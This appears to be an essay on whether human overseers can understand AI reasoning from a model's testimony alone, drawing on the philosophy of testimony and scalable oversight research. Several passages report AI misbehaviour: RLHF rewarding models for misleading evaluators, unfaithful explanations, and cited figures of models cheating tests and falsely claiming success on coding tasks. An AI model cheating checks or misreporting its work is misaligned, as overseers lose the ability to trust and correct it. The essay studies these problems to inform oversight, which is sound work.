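# Can Human Overseers Understand AI Reasoning from Testimony Alone?

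## What does an overseer need to understand, and what can a model tell her?

In AI research, an overseer is a person who must approve, reject, grade or correct what an AI model produces. Often she cannot repeat the model's work, because it would take too long or because she lacks the skill. She then depends on what the model tells her, which is a verdict (its bare answer) and perhaps an explanation. Philosophers have asked since Plato what a listener can learn from a speaker's word. AI researchers face the same question in practice, because people train and supervise models by judging what the models write.

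Suppose a company's ledger for the year has 1,000 entries, and a model audits it and reports that the accounts are wrong. The overseer is a manager with no training in accounting and one afternoon before she must sign the accounts, so she cannot redo the audit. The model's verdict is right, because in entry 612 a clerk recorded a customer's £40,000 deposit as income before the company had delivered the goods. But the manager has only the model's one-sentence report, which doesn't identify the entry or explain the error.

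### Four things she might gain

She might gain only a true belief. If the model returned "wrong" for every ledger, she would be right this time, but she would have believed the same of a flawless ledger. In *Understanding and Testimony*, Hazlett discusses a similar case from Plato's *Theaetetus*, in which jurors reach the correct verdict without knowledge because hearsay persuades them of something only an eyewitness could know.

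To know that the verdict is right, the manager needs a good reason to rely on the model. Suppose the company had tested the model on 500 old ledgers whose faults its accountants had already found, and the model had judged nearly all of them correctly. The philosopher Malfatti gives the everyday example of a pupil who comes to know that Columbus discovered America in 1492 because her teacher says so, provided she has good reasons to trust the teacher (or none to distrust her) and nothing else counts against the belief. With the test results, the manager seems to be in much the same position as the pupil, since she knows that the accounts are wrong but not why.

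Understanding the subject means grasping why the verdict is right, well enough to explain it and apply it to new cases. A person can hear the reason and still lack this understanding. Suppose the model adds that entry 612 records a deposit as income. The manager can repeat that to her board, but if she cannot see what is wrong with counting a deposit as income, she is like someone who knows that faulty wiring burned a house down but cannot imagine how wiring starts a fire. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, quotes the classicist Myles Burnyeat on a similar case, a schoolboy who knows that certain propositions prove a theorem but does not see how they fit together. Grimm also reports a test from the philosopher Alison Hills, the ability to draw conclusions in a new case. Someone who understands why a heavy brick broke the window can infer that a drop of rain would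 not have. A manager who understands the ledger sees that the company owes the customer either the goods or the money, so the deposit is a debt until delivery. She can then work out that an annual subscription paid in advance also begins as a debt, even though the model never mentioned subscriptions.

Hazlett doubts that ordinary speech makes this distinction. The person with the burned house could just as naturally say that she understands why it burned (the wiring) but doesn't get how the fire started. He also thinks that the ability to handle new cases is a result of understanding, not part of it. Neither doubt matters much for oversight, because the manager will see other ledgers, and her ability to handle them makes a real difference whatever we call it.

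Understanding the model is separate from understanding the accounts. It means knowing what in the model produced the verdict, well enough to predict its other verdicts. Suppose the model flagged entry 612 because £40,000 is a round sum, and round sums were associated with errors in its training data. Its explanation about deposits is sound accounting, but researchers would call it unfaithful because it misreports what led the model to its verdict. The manager who learned from the explanation understands the accounts, but she wrongly expects the model to catch a misrecorded deposit of £38,417. An engineer who has traced the flag to the round sum could predict that miss without knowing any accounting, so a person can have either kind of understanding without the other.

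Watching the model's processing does not by itself tell the overseer how the model arrived at an output. Arbital's *Informed oversight* includes this access as a proposed remedy for an overseer who cannot tell from the output alone, but she must then understand something of how the model's mind works, which is what she was missing.

### Testimony, narrow and broad

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines testimony, in the narrow sense, as a speaker's assertion of a declarative sentence to a hearer or an audience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* counts a belief as formed from testimony whenever someone tells a person something and she accepts it. If a model tells an overseer "The accounts are wrong" and she takes its word for it, her belief comes from testimony in this sense.

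Hazlett calls this picture "overly simple". People also show each other things, tell stories and explain, and explaining often involves comparisons and questions from both sides. A model's explanation might include the question of what the manager would owe the customer if the factory burned down tomorrow. Hazlett still counts an exchange as testimony when the hearer would give up what she learned if the speaker proved not to be credible, may send anyone who wants the underlying evidence back to the speaker, and may blame the speaker if what she learned turns out to be wrong. He argues that explanations can have all of these features, and that the features are missing when the hearer has simply been persuaded by another person's argument.

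The manager can therefore come to accept the model's reply in two ways. If she accepts that deposits are debts because the model has a good record, she is relying on testimony in the broad sense. If the question about the factory lets her see for herself that deposits are debts, she would keep that view even if she learned that the model is a poor auditor. She still has only the model's word that entry 612 was a deposit. Philosophers known as optimists think that understanding itself can pass from speaker to hearer as knowledge does, while those known as pessimists deny it.

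### What "without doing the work" can mean

The claim that someone can understand a verdict "without doing the work" can be read in at least three ways. On a modest reading, the manager does not audit 1,000 entries from scratch, but she reads the model's working line by line and agrees with each line. On a stronger reading, she does not follow the derivation either, and checks only the invoice behind entry 612. On a very strong reading, she checks no step at all.

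In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on supervising language models, Bowman (2023) wants the human to end up fully understanding why an answer is correct, using the model as a tool without deferring to it much. This saves the overseer little work beyond finding the answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long statement of Google DeepMind's approach, gives an example that saves her more. A model drafts a contract of several thousand pages, which even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify. A second model points to a flaw in a few lines, and a person judges those lines. This saves a lot of work because one flaw is enough to show that the contract is defective, but she could not confirm a report that the contract was sound by checking any single passage.

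### What different oversight tasks require

An overseer needs the least understanding when she only has to approve or refuse an action. If the model recommends holding back the accounts, the manager needs to know with confidence that this is the right thing to do, but she doesn't need to know why. Bowman gives the example of a model that proposes molecules for treating a new disease. A tentative answer of unknown reliability is close to useless, so he would accept a method that leaves many questions open if people can trust the answers it does give.

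To correct a mistake in the accounts, the overseer has to find the entry, move the £40,000 from income to what the company owes, and see which other figures change. She can't do this if she is told only that "the accounts are wrong". She has to understand the accounting, at least around entry 612. If the model made the mistake, for example by flagging a sound entry, knowing some accounting lets her overrule it in that case. To prevent the mistake from happening again, she also needs some understanding of what in the model caused it.

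What an overseer needs in order to set a rule for new cases also depends on the rule. She needs to understand the accounting to tell clerks how to record every advance payment. If the rule is about which ledgers the model may audit without review, she needs to be able to predict the model, either from understanding it or from its test record on ledgers similar enough to the new ones.

An overseer who grades answers for training needs to know more than whether each answer is right, because a good grade strengthens whatever produced the answer. If the manager rewards the correct verdict on entry 612, she may also be rewarding the habit of flagging round sums. Shah and colleagues therefore describe an ideal in which the overseer knows everything the model "knew" when it produced an output, and endorses only the right outputs.

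### Why graders can reward what merely looks right

The usual way of training on human grades is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Shah and colleagues describe it, people compare responses that a model has written and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to predict what people will prefer. The developers then adjust the first model so that its responses score highly with the reward model. The method is appealing because judging a response is easier and cheaper than writing a good one, but it works only to the extent that people can judge the responses.

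Now suppose the manager compares two audits. One is a single line, "Entry 612 is a deposit, not income". The other runs to twelve pages, cites accounting standards and clears the accounts. If she cannot check either, she may well prefer the longer one, and training will move the model towards writing more audits like it. Something similar happens in practice, as reward models give higher scores to longer responses even when those responses are no better. Shah and colleagues suggest that raters may be rewarding informative answers, which tend to be long, or may simply like length. They add that raters who are tired or struggle to assess the content may fall back on the rule that longer is better.

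Asking for an explanation along with the verdict does not remove the problem, because the grader judges the explanation too, and Shah and colleagues warn of convincing explanations given in bad faith. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on testing oversight methods, Michael (2024) called it well documented that RLHF can reward a model for misleading its evaluators. This can happen without the model planning to deceive, because graders penalise the errors they notice, and the errors that survive training tend to be those they miss.

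### From Christiano's experts to scalable oversight

Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind RLHF, posed the problem in an early Arbital post, *Human arguments and AI control*. He compared two definitions of a good action: one he would judge good after long, idealised reflection, and one he would judge good after hearing a detailed explanation of its advantages, disadvantages and alternatives. Nobody can carry out the idealised reflection, but a developer could train a model to produce the explanations. But the training would select explanations for being compelling, without relying on the model's honesty or wish to help, and the listener would have to tell good actions from bad ones by the explanations alone. The explanations would therefore have to teach unfamiliar concepts and present evidence both for and against a conclusion.

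Models of the time could not explain themselves well enough for anyone to study this directly, so Christiano proposed studying people. In his proposal, a group of physicists advises an undergraduate who must predict the result of a new high-energy experiment. The physicists don't care about the student or the truth. The student has little time, is unfamiliar with the subject's many abstractions, and controls only what the experts are rewarded for. In the simplest scheme, one expert makes a recommendation, another argues against it, and the student rewards whichever is more persuasive. Christiano asked whether any scheme could bring the student's decisions close to those the experts would make if they cared.

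Christiano measures success by the quality of the decision, so a student who learned to always pick the right prediction without understanding the physics would pass. He also listed reasons why models might be harder to deal with than physicists: they might be unable to explain themselves, their thinking might be far stranger to us, and they might not share human experts' tendency to follow the norms of civil argument or their limited skill at deception. He expected the strangeness to matter more than the gap in ability, since experts with plenty of time are already far more capable than a novice with little time.

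The field that studies this problem is called scalable oversight. Michael defines it as giving a good training signal for work that the overseer can neither do nor check herself. Its best-known proposals are debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers before a weaker judge, and amplification, which splits a hard question into parts that assistants can answer. Researchers in the field have different goals for the overseer. Bowman wants her to understand why the answer is correct. Shah and colleagues want her feedback to be as good as if she also understood all of the model's reasons for its output and could reflect without limit. She might give such feedback without having that understanding herself.

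By 2025 some models already gave answers to hard science questions that non-experts, and sometimes experts, found difficult to follow. Researchers now worry most about safety research done by AI. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next generation of agents is safe, while people review the results much as a funding body reviews work it has paid for. An accountant with enough time could settle a dispute over a ledger, but much of this research consists of what the paper calls hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A reviewer's approval is then poor evidence that the work is right.

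Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own figures for how models behave on coding tasks that are impossible to complete. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. These tasks are an extreme case, and Bowkis and colleagues grant that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. But they argue that training on approval leaves the errors that reviewers overlook, and that some of those will be unlike anything a human colleague would do. For instance, an agent might save a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can read it. A reviewer could correct that error once someone pointed it out. Bowkis and colleagues also expect that some solutions may rest on arguments no human can follow, in which case a reviewer could not identify the error at all.

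## Can understanding be passed on by telling?

Pessimists and optimists agree that testimony can transmit propositional knowledge, or knowledge that something is the case, such as the date of Columbus's voyage. Pessimism, as Hazlett states it, is the view that testimony cannot transmit understanding in the sense that it can transmit propositional knowledge.

Pessimists accept that teachers help their students understand. In *Can Understanding Be Transmitted by Testimony?*, a talk defending pessimism, Tanigawa (2025) quotes the pessimist Linda Zagzebski, who allows that a good teacher can sometimes recreate the conditions that produce understanding and hope that the student acquires it. But Zagzebski denies that a teacher can pass on understanding itself the way a teacher can pass on the date of an event.

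Malfatti (2019) observes in *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?* that the conditions that let a pupil know what her teacher tells her do not guarantee that she will understand it. A physicist who understands relativity deeply may explain it as clearly as she can to a man who trusts every word, and he may still not understand it.

### The house fire

Much of the debate concerns the philosopher Duncan Pritchard's example of a burned house. In his version, a father who understands why the house burned down tells his young son that faulty wiring was the cause, which means little to the boy. Pritchard concludes that the boy now knows why the house burned down, because he knows that faulty wiring caused it, but does not understand why.

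According to Hills, someone who understands why an event happened can draw conclusions in a new case, follow an explanation of the event, give one herself, infer the effect when she learns of the cause, and name the cause when she learns of the effect. Hills calls this set of abilities "cognitive control", and the boy lacks it. He can repeat what his father said, but if he later noticed a frayed cable behind the curtains of the new house, he would see no danger in it.

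Hazlett objects that Pritchard relies on intuition to claim that the boy doesn't understand why the house burned down, but on a theory to claim that he knows why. The theory is that knowing why something happened is just knowing that it happened because of such-and-such. Hazlett thinks ordinary speech doesn't distinguish knowing why from understanding why. This is a fair objection to that contrast, but pessimists don't need it. The boy certainly knows *that* faulty wiring caused the fire, and the sentence he learned this from did not give him understanding.

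Still, the father said only one sentence, and he could have gone on to explain that a loose connection gets hot and that the heat can ignite whatever touches it. To show that no amount of telling would have been enough, pessimists need a general argument about what understanding is.

### Is understanding an achievement?

Pritchard's own argument is that understanding is an intellectual achievement. By an achievement he means a success that a person owes to her ability, where she either overcomes a significant obstacle or exercises a significant level of ability. Hazlett reconstructs the argument like this:

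1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
2. Nothing that a person gains through testimony is an intellectual achievement.
3. Therefore, no one can gain understanding through testimony.

The philosopher Kenneth Boyd rejects the first premise because understanding is often easy. Hazlett gives the example of someone who comes home to a shredded pillow and finds the dog chewing a scrap of it. She understands at once why the pillow is in pieces, and nobody would congratulate her on it. She would have understood just as quickly if her flatmate had phoned to say that the dog had shredded the pillow.

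The second premise also looks weak. To learn something from another person, a hearer must have the concepts in the claim, work out what the speaker means, and form some view of whether the speaker is reliable and sincere. This can be hard when the speaker is an expert. Someone who learns from a physicist that decoherence prevents us from observing superpositions has done far more than the owner of the dog. In a later paper that Tanigawa quotes, Malfatti suggests that Pritchard's argument seems compelling because its examples compare knowledge that is easy to acquire with understanding that is hard to acquire.

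These replies seem right about effort, but Tanigawa points out that they don't explain the house fire case. However much effort the boy puts into grasping his father's sentence, he gains knowledge but not understanding, so something other than effort must explain the difference.

### Does it take an ability that only practice gives?

Zagzebski and Hills explain the difference between knowledge and understanding in terms of ability. Zagzebski describes understanding as a state people reach by learning an art or skill. If understanding consists at least partly of abilities, and testimony cannot transmit abilities, then testimony cannot transmit understanding. Malfatti gives the example of a footballer on the bench who listens to advice about taking penalties. He may follow every word and trust the speaker blindly, but he still has to kick the ball himself to learn how to score.

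Hazlett's view that these abilities result from understanding would block this argument. He says that the feeling that everything has clicked into place also results from understanding. Suppose a driver whose car is lurching down the road suddenly realises that the parking brake is on. Her "a-ha!" results from understanding what was wrong, so it cannot be part of that understanding. Similarly, a person can predict the effects of a climate policy because she understands why the climate is changing.

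A mental state can involve abilities that nobody can pass on by telling. For example, anyone who knows a fact must be able to draw the most obvious conclusions from it. Testimony cannot transmit that ability, but people still accept that it can transmit knowledge.

People often come to understand something by explaining it, which might suggest that the ability to explain comes first. Hazlett replies that a person may stumble through an explanation, understand the matter as a result, and then be able to explain it. Similarly, a hotel guest who gropes along the wall of a dark room until she finds the light switch learns where it is, and from then on she is able to find it.

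Hazlett's distinction defeats the argument as stated, but it helps the optimist less than it may seem. If understanding always brings these abilities, then a hearer without them doesn't understand, whether or not those abilities are part of understanding. So the boy doesn't understand on either view. The optimist needs a case in which telling someone something gives her a new ability, but Hills says that cognitive control comes from practice.

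Hazlett finds such a case in cookery. The chef Jacques Pépin explains how to test whether meat is done by comparing it with the muscle below the thumb. When the index finger lightly touches the thumb, the muscle feels like rare meat when pressed. With the middle finger added it feels like medium rare, with the ring finger medium, and with the little finger well done. A cook who hears this can test a steak correctly on the first attempt. But she could already press things and compare how firm they are, and Pépin only gave her something to compare the steak with. The example shows that words can complete an ability the hearer mostly has already, but it doesn't show that they can create one from nothing.

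### Does telling only pass on propositions?

In Plato's example, jurors cannot know from hearsay what an eyewitness knows. Understanding might likewise require direct acquaintance with the thing understood, but Hazlett thinks this requirement is too demanding. People can understand why a historical event happened even if it took place long before they were born, and a parent can understand why the ice cream is gone without having seen the children take it.

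Zagzebski has a better argument. She says that understanding something means seeing how its parts relate to one another and perhaps to the whole, and that the mind may represent these relations in maps, graphs, diagrams and three-dimensional models. If testimony can only pass on propositions, and understanding is not a matter of accepting propositions, then testimony cannot pass on understanding.

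Hazlett first points out that some ordinary knowledge is also hard to put into sentences. He knows exactly where Traverse City is in Michigan, but can only tell someone by pointing to a spot on his hand, which works because the lower part of the state is shaped like a mitten. This is still knowledge that the city is in a certain place, so a map or picture can be essential to propositional knowledge.

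Hazlett's main reply is that the argument assumes the overly simple picture of testimony, which leaves out explaining. Alfred Hitchcock, for example, explained suspense by comparing two scenes with a bomb under a table. If the bomb goes off, the audience is surprised, and if it doesn't, the audience feels suspense. Hazlett also borrows a case from Adam Green, another optimist, in which someone asks a father whether his daughter is an introvert or an extrovert. Instead of choosing, the father says that she steals the show at dinner parties, that these parties exhaust her, and that she is nevertheless genuinely gregarious. His answer gives the listener a picture of the daughter that neither label would have given.

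Pessimists could define testimony narrowly enough to exclude such conversations, but Hazlett thinks, probably rightly, that this would make their view uninteresting. A wide definition could do the same to the optimists' view, since Zagzebski already grants that good teachers can bring students to understand. The two sides disagree only if someone who understands an explanation depends on the speaker in the same way as someone who takes their word for a fact.

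Hazlett says she can, because she may accept the explanation only as long as she finds the speaker credible. This is the hardest part of his view to assess. If she sees for herself how two things are connected, it isn't clear why she would still need to find the speaker credible. If she does need to, a pessimist will ask whether she has really seen the connection.

### What the hearer already has

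Paulina Sliwa avoids this difficulty by treating understanding as a kind of knowledge. On her view, someone who knows that a claim is true but doesn't understand why simply knows fewer facts than someone who does. She imagines two friends, Mary and Eleanor, who both know that eating meat is wrong (the example assumes it is), but only Mary understands why. Mary can tell Eleanor the missing reasons, and then Eleanor understands too. Sliwa could treat the boy the same way, since his father can tell him about loose connections and heat.

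A hearer can know that one thing is a reason for another without seeing how. In *Why You Cannot Make People Better by Telling them What is Good*, Hlobil argues that nobody can acquire the ability to make an inference merely by accepting testimony. Suppose someone tells you that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the axioms of set theory. You still cannot derive the theorem from the axioms alone. You have only gained an extra premise, that if the axioms are true then so is the theorem. You can combine this premise with the axioms to reach the theorem, but you could already make inferences of that kind.

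Pépin's cook fits this description rather well, since she adds a new fact to a skill she already had. Eleanor's case depends on what she can already do. If Mary tells her that animals suffer on farms, and Eleanor already sees why suffering counts against a practice, that fact is all she needs. If she doesn't see why, learning that suffering counts will leave her in the boy's position.

Stephen Grimm is an optimist even though he agrees that understanding is an ability. He argues that knowledge, understanding and practical skill can each be easy or hard to pass on, depending on what the speaker has to get across. On this view, the boy's failure is evidence about wiring and small children more than about understanding in general.

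Boyd gives the fullest account of the hearer's contribution in *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*. He starts by observing that nobody takes in testimony passively. Even someone who has never heard of Frida Kahlo must understand the sentence "Frida Kahlo died in 1954" to learn from it. An admirer of Kahlo who hears that a lost painting has turned up learns much more from a single sentence, because she can relate it to what she already knows about Kahlo. Boyd calls testimony "predominantly deferential" when the hearer's own beliefs contribute little to explaining and justifying what she comes to believe, and "cooperative" when they contribute significantly.

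In Boyd's main example, Sascha believes it is wrong to eat intelligent creatures, because the value of their lives outweighs the pleasure of eating them. He orders cuttlefish in a restaurant, and his sister Audrey says he shouldn't eat cuttlefish because they are really smart. Sascha already grasps how an animal's intelligence bears on whether he should eat it, so he can apply this to what Audrey tells him, and he now understands why he shouldn't eat cuttlefish.

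The same could happen with the ledger. If the manager already understands why a gift voucher is a debt until someone spends it, the model only needs to tell her that entry 612 was a customer's deposit, and she will probably see why it wasn't income.

Boyd considers the objection that Audrey only gives Sascha a fact, from which he infers the rest. Testimony would then be only a basis for understanding, as when a colleague describes bad working conditions and you conclude for yourself that you ought to join the union. Boyd replies that this objection assumes testimony must be deferential, and that testimony can still be the source of what a hearer learns when she works part of it out herself.

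Boyd also distinguishes a source of understanding from a mere cause. Suppose a professor suggests that a student try to prove a theorem by contradiction. The student finds the proof and understands it, and she would still understand it if she stopped trusting the professor, so the professor is only a cause of her understanding. Boyd thinks Sascha is different because he relies on Audrey's word and would lose his new understanding if he stopped trusting her.

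This test works for the cuttlefish, but it also shows what Sascha takes on trust. If Audrey turned out to be unreliable, he would stop believing that cuttlefish are intelligent, but he would still see why intelligence matters, because he didn't learn that from her. Another of Boyd's examples is less convincing. Sarah knows that hitting her sister is wrong because it hurts her, but she hasn't realized that her brother suffers too. When she hits him, her mother tells her that this is just as wrong. Boyd says that if Sarah came to distrust her mother's moral advice, she would stop believing that it was wrong to hit her brother, and so would no longer understand why. But her brother is crying in front of her, and once her mother's remark has made her notice this, she hardly needs to trust her mother to understand why hitting him is wrong.

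### Speakers who lack the understanding they give

Malfatti argues that a speaker can give someone else an understanding that she lacks herself. Her example is Lilith, a science teacher who denies that human activity is warming the climate. Lilith's school asks her to run a seminar on climate change. She masters the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and teaches them well, because she thinks it is her duty to present the view of most scientists. Her students don't know that she disbelieves it.

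Malfatti distinguishes between understanding a theory and using it to understand the world. To understand a theory, a person must know which claims belong to it and how they depend on one another, and be able to draw inferences and make predictions from them. She must also know what the world would be like if the theory were true, and which mechanisms would then produce what we observe. She need not believe the theory. A historian of astronomy, for example, can understand Ptolemy's system without believing that the planets move as he described. Lilith meets all these conditions. On a school trip, she could point to a glacier and explain why it is retreating according to the theory.

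Lilith doesn't understand climate change itself, though. Many philosophers would say this is because her beliefs about its cause are false. Others doubt that understanding requires true beliefs, since physicists learn about real gases from a model whose molecules have no size and do not attract one another. Malfatti thinks even they should deny that Lilith understands climate change, because she knows of a better-supported rival to her own view, has no good answer to it, and disagrees with nearly all the experts without being an expert herself.

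Lilith can give her students everything they still need for understanding. She never says "according to the theory", so they assume she believes what she says, and they come to believe it too. They are not credulous, and when a claim puzzles them, they ask questions until she shows them how it fits with the rest. Malfatti concludes that the students understand why the climate is changing, although Lilith doesn't. Malfatti requires the speaker to understand the theory that the hearers use to understand the phenomenon.

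Malfatti adds a second case to answer a possible objection, that Lilith merely passes on the understanding of the scientists whose reports she read. In this case, Lilith's sister tells her that the rat population of southern India is exploding. Lilith works out that, if the theory is right, rapid warming and water shortages there could have wiped out the rats' predators, such as cats. Malfatti supposes that this explanation is correct and that no scientist has thought of it. When Lilith explains it in class, her students are the first people to understand why there are so many rats.

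If Malfatti is right, a speaker's disbelief need not stop her hearers from understanding. But the example doesn't settle the dispute with the pessimists, because Malfatti assumes that Lilith transmits her understanding of the theory to the class. A pessimist would say that Lilith transmitted only facts for the students to believe, and created the conditions in which they could come to understand the theory themselves.

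Malfatti's condition also applies only to hearers who start with little or no understanding of the subject. Someone who starts with more can learn from speakers who don't understand it. Tanigawa mentions a detective who comes to understand a crime from several witnesses, none of whom understands it.

### Moral verdicts

Hazlett leaves moral verdicts out of his discussion because they raise further questions. Bernard Williams imagined a student who understands a professor's moral conclusion but not the reasoning behind it, and thought nobody would say the student had reason to accept the conclusion on the professor's authority. The philosophers who took up this example mostly discuss what they call pure moral testimony. In Hlobil's definition, the hearer bases a moral belief solely on someone else's word and does not come to understand why it is true. These philosophers disagree about whether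 she should rely on a verdict when she doesn't understand the reasons for it.

Robert Hopkins distinguishes two kinds of pessimism about moral testimony. The first is that testimony cannot provide moral knowledge at all. McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, rejects this view, arguing that all the major theories of how testimony justifies belief treat moral and non-moral claims alike. Hopkins himself holds the second, that testimony can provide moral knowledge but people should not use it, because morality requires them to grasp the reasons for themselves.

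An example of Sliwa's shows why this can seem plausible. Sam sees a child drowning in a lake. He thinks saving the child would be good, but he is wearing an expensive new suit and can't decide what to do. He phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Hills would say that he does the right thing but that his action lacks moral worth, because a morally worthy agent acts for the reasons that make the action right. The rescue is right because the child would otherwise die, but Sam acts because his friend told him to. His knowledge is also of little use beyond this case. If he doesn't see why a life matters more than a suit, he may have to ask again when an adult is drowning.

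Sliwa agrees that something has gone wrong but doesn't blame the testimony. She thinks Sam is at fault for not knowing something so obvious. In other cases, she thinks the question was too controversial for the hearer to defer, or the hearer was reluctant to make a decision that was hers to make. None of this shows that moral testimony is bad in itself.

David Enoch goes further and argues that people are sometimes obliged to defer. If my adviser is more reliable than I am on some moral question, and a mistake would seriously harm a third person, I owe it to that person to follow the advice, even if I would learn more by judging for myself. Enoch concedes that reaching the right judgement without deferring is a greater moral achievement. This concession seems right, because the child in the lake is better off if Sam phones than if he guesses, even if he deserves little credit for it.

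Andreas Mogensen doubts that the friend could remove the problem by explaining the reasons as well. In his example, a friend tells Danielle that a war is unjust and why, and she takes the friend's word for both. Her reliance on her friend's moral views seems no less troubling than if the friend had given no reasons. Boyd answers that it troubles us because Danielle contributes almost nothing, and that Sascha's case is different because he brings reasons of his own. The most important lesson of the moral cases for testimony in general seems to be that a hearer who takes an explanation entirely on trust gains more beliefs but may understand none of them.

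Hlobil offers an explanation that he thinks optimists could accept too. Suppose you have promised to mow his lawn, but you are a committed utilitarian who thinks that only increases in happiness give anyone a reason to act. He tells you that the promise is a good reason to mow the lawn, and you believe him because he is more likely to be right. You can now mow the lawn because you promised *and* because he says that promises count, but you still can't do it simply because you promised, since you don't see how a promise could be a reason. It may be true that you should mow the lawn, but moral testimony alone cannot make anyone more virtuous, because virtue includes the ability to reason directly from the promise to the act.

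There may also be more to moral understanding than knowing why an action is right or wrong. Dishaw (2024), in *The Object of Moral Understanding*, describes a hedge fund manager who plans to buy the rights to a vital medicine and raise its price. He can explain why this would be wrong, but he doesn't see its wrongness as a reason not to do it. Dishaw also describes Anna, a journalist deciding whether to tell her family about a dangerous assignment. She sees that the truth would worry them and that hiding it would mean lying, and she treats both as reasons, but she weighs them wrongly and decides to lie. She doesn't understand why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe that it is, yet she partly understands her situation. If Dishaw is right, a perfect explanation of a moral verdict could still leave the hearer without the understanding needed to act on it.

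### How much the hearer must do

Both sides can accept that the hearer has to contribute something. She needs the concepts used in the explanation, and she has to connect what she hears with what she already believes. This is why the sentence about faulty wiring would satisfy an electrician but would not help the boy understand. Both sides can also agree that a speaker who knows what the hearer already understands can leave her very little to work out.

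Part of the remaining disagreement is about the word "transmit". Tanigawa reports that Malfatti's later paper distinguishes a strict conception from a liberal one. On the strict conception, a speaker transmits something only if the hearer depends on her completely and she deserves all the credit. Very little passes between people in this sense, not even most knowledge. On the liberal conception, the testimony only has to play a robust and salient part in causing what the hearer gains, and the speaker and hearer can share the credit. Teachers transmit understanding to students all the time in this sense.

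Tanigawa accepts the liberal conception but still defends pessimism, because he thinks the comparison with knowledge fails for another reason. Suppose your hunches about the weather are reliable, and you have a hunch that it will rain tomorrow. He says you know that it will rain, because your belief is reliably linked to the truth, but you don't understand it, because nothing justifies the belief by your own standards. Philosophers call the reliable link objective justification and the grounds that satisfy you subjective justification. Tanigawa claims that objective justification is passed on whenever testimony succeeds, so when the father tells his son about the wiring, the boy's belief inherits the reliable link. It doesn't inherit the father's grounds, because the boy lacks the background to appreciate them. The father can state his grounds, but whether they justify the belief to the boy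 depends on what the boy knows and how well he can reason.

An optimist could answer that any successful exchange depends on background the hearer already has. The boy needs some idea of what wiring is before he can learn anything from the sentence. If we count that background as part of a successful exchange when knowledge is passed on, it isn't obvious why we shouldn't also count the further background that understanding requires. Tanigawa would presumably reply that the further background varies much more between hearers, which is true, but that looks like a difference of degree.

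Optimists and pessimists still disagree about how much a hearer who understands something depends on the speaker's word. Suppose the father explains to his son how a loose connection heats up, and the son follows the explanation. Years later the father admits that he only guessed what caused the fire. The son no longer knows why his house burned down, but he can still see how bad wiring could burn down a house. A pessimist will say this is because the son worked that part out for himself with his father's help. An optimist can reply that the son has never seen a wire overheat and still has only his father's word that wires do.

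## Do our reasons for trusting human experts apply to models?

Most of what anyone believes rests on other people's word. Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) lists things he believes but has no evidence for, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of the carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. He might never manage it for relativity, since he had struggled with first-year calculus.

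Hardwig argues that a layperson can rationally believe something on an expert's word, because the layperson can have good reasons to believe that the expert has good reasons. The layperson may know that the expert has carried out a long and systematic inquiry, even if he can't follow it. Since the expert's judgement is better informed, the layperson should usually defer, even if his own objection still seems good to him after the expert has dismissed it.

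Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues got a given number in it. He concludes that either a person can know something "vicariously", perhaps without fully understanding it, or only the group knows it. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi agrees that experts depend on each other but rejects Hardwig's claim that the layperson has no evidence.

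Hardwig adds that a chain of such appeals is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. The chain may not end that way when the manager relies on the model's audit. If the model flagged entry 612 because £40,000 is a round sum, nobody in the chain had seen what was wrong with the accounts. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) are more permissive, saying in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that a system can give justified outputs without intentions or any understanding of truth, as long as it reliably tracks the truth.

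A related worry is that if a model knows nothing, nobody may be able to come to know anything by relying on it. This worry comes from what philosophers call counter-closure principles, on which a person who infers one thing from another knows the conclusion only if she knows the premise. But even if the model knows nothing, the manager knows that it returned "wrong" and knows its results on the 500 old ledgers, and she can reason from those facts.

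An overseer needs reasons to think the model is reliable. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what reasons a novice could have to trust one expert over another when they disagree. He lists five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts offer, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Nearly all of this evidence is about the experts rather than the question itself. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that a novice has little hope of settling the question directly, since the experts' training gives them a large advantage.

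### Can a model give its word?

Some philosophers think that hearing a claim gives us a reason to believe it. Goldman quotes Tyler Burge's principle that a person may accept something presented to her as true if she understands it and has no stronger reason not to. If models can't assert anything, it isn't clear that they present anything as true, so Burge's principle may not cover them.

One argument that models can't assert anything is that asserting involves deciding to say something, usually something one believes, and it is far from obvious that models decide or believe anything. Almotahari (2025) argues in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* that this is too quick. Someone who still accepts the argument could say that models instead make "quasi-assertions", which pass on knowledge in the same way. Almotahari quotes Freiman and Miller's example of an airport loudspeaker.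 Passengers learn the same thing from an announcement whether an employee or a computer makes it, so the employee's beliefs and intentions don't seem to matter.

Almotahari intends his own argument to withstand this reply. He says that, in the ideal case, a speaker passes on knowledge by cooperating with the hearer, which means taking the hearer's aims into account when deciding what to say. He calls this attitude "discursive respect". People who benefit from it in a joint activity owe it in return, because otherwise they are free riding. So if models had discursive respect for us, we would owe them respect too. Almotahari thinks we don't owe them respect, and concludes that present-day models don't cooperate and so can't assert. Calling their outputs quasi-assertions doesn't avoid the problem, because quasi-assertions either depend on cooperation, in which case models can't make them, or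 pass on knowledge in some other way.

The weakest step in this argument is inferring what models are like from what we owe them. Someone who finds models cooperative could reason in the opposite direction and conclude that we do owe them something. The argument also reveals little about less than ideal speakers, even though the manager could learn a great deal from a bored accountant who cares only about his fee.

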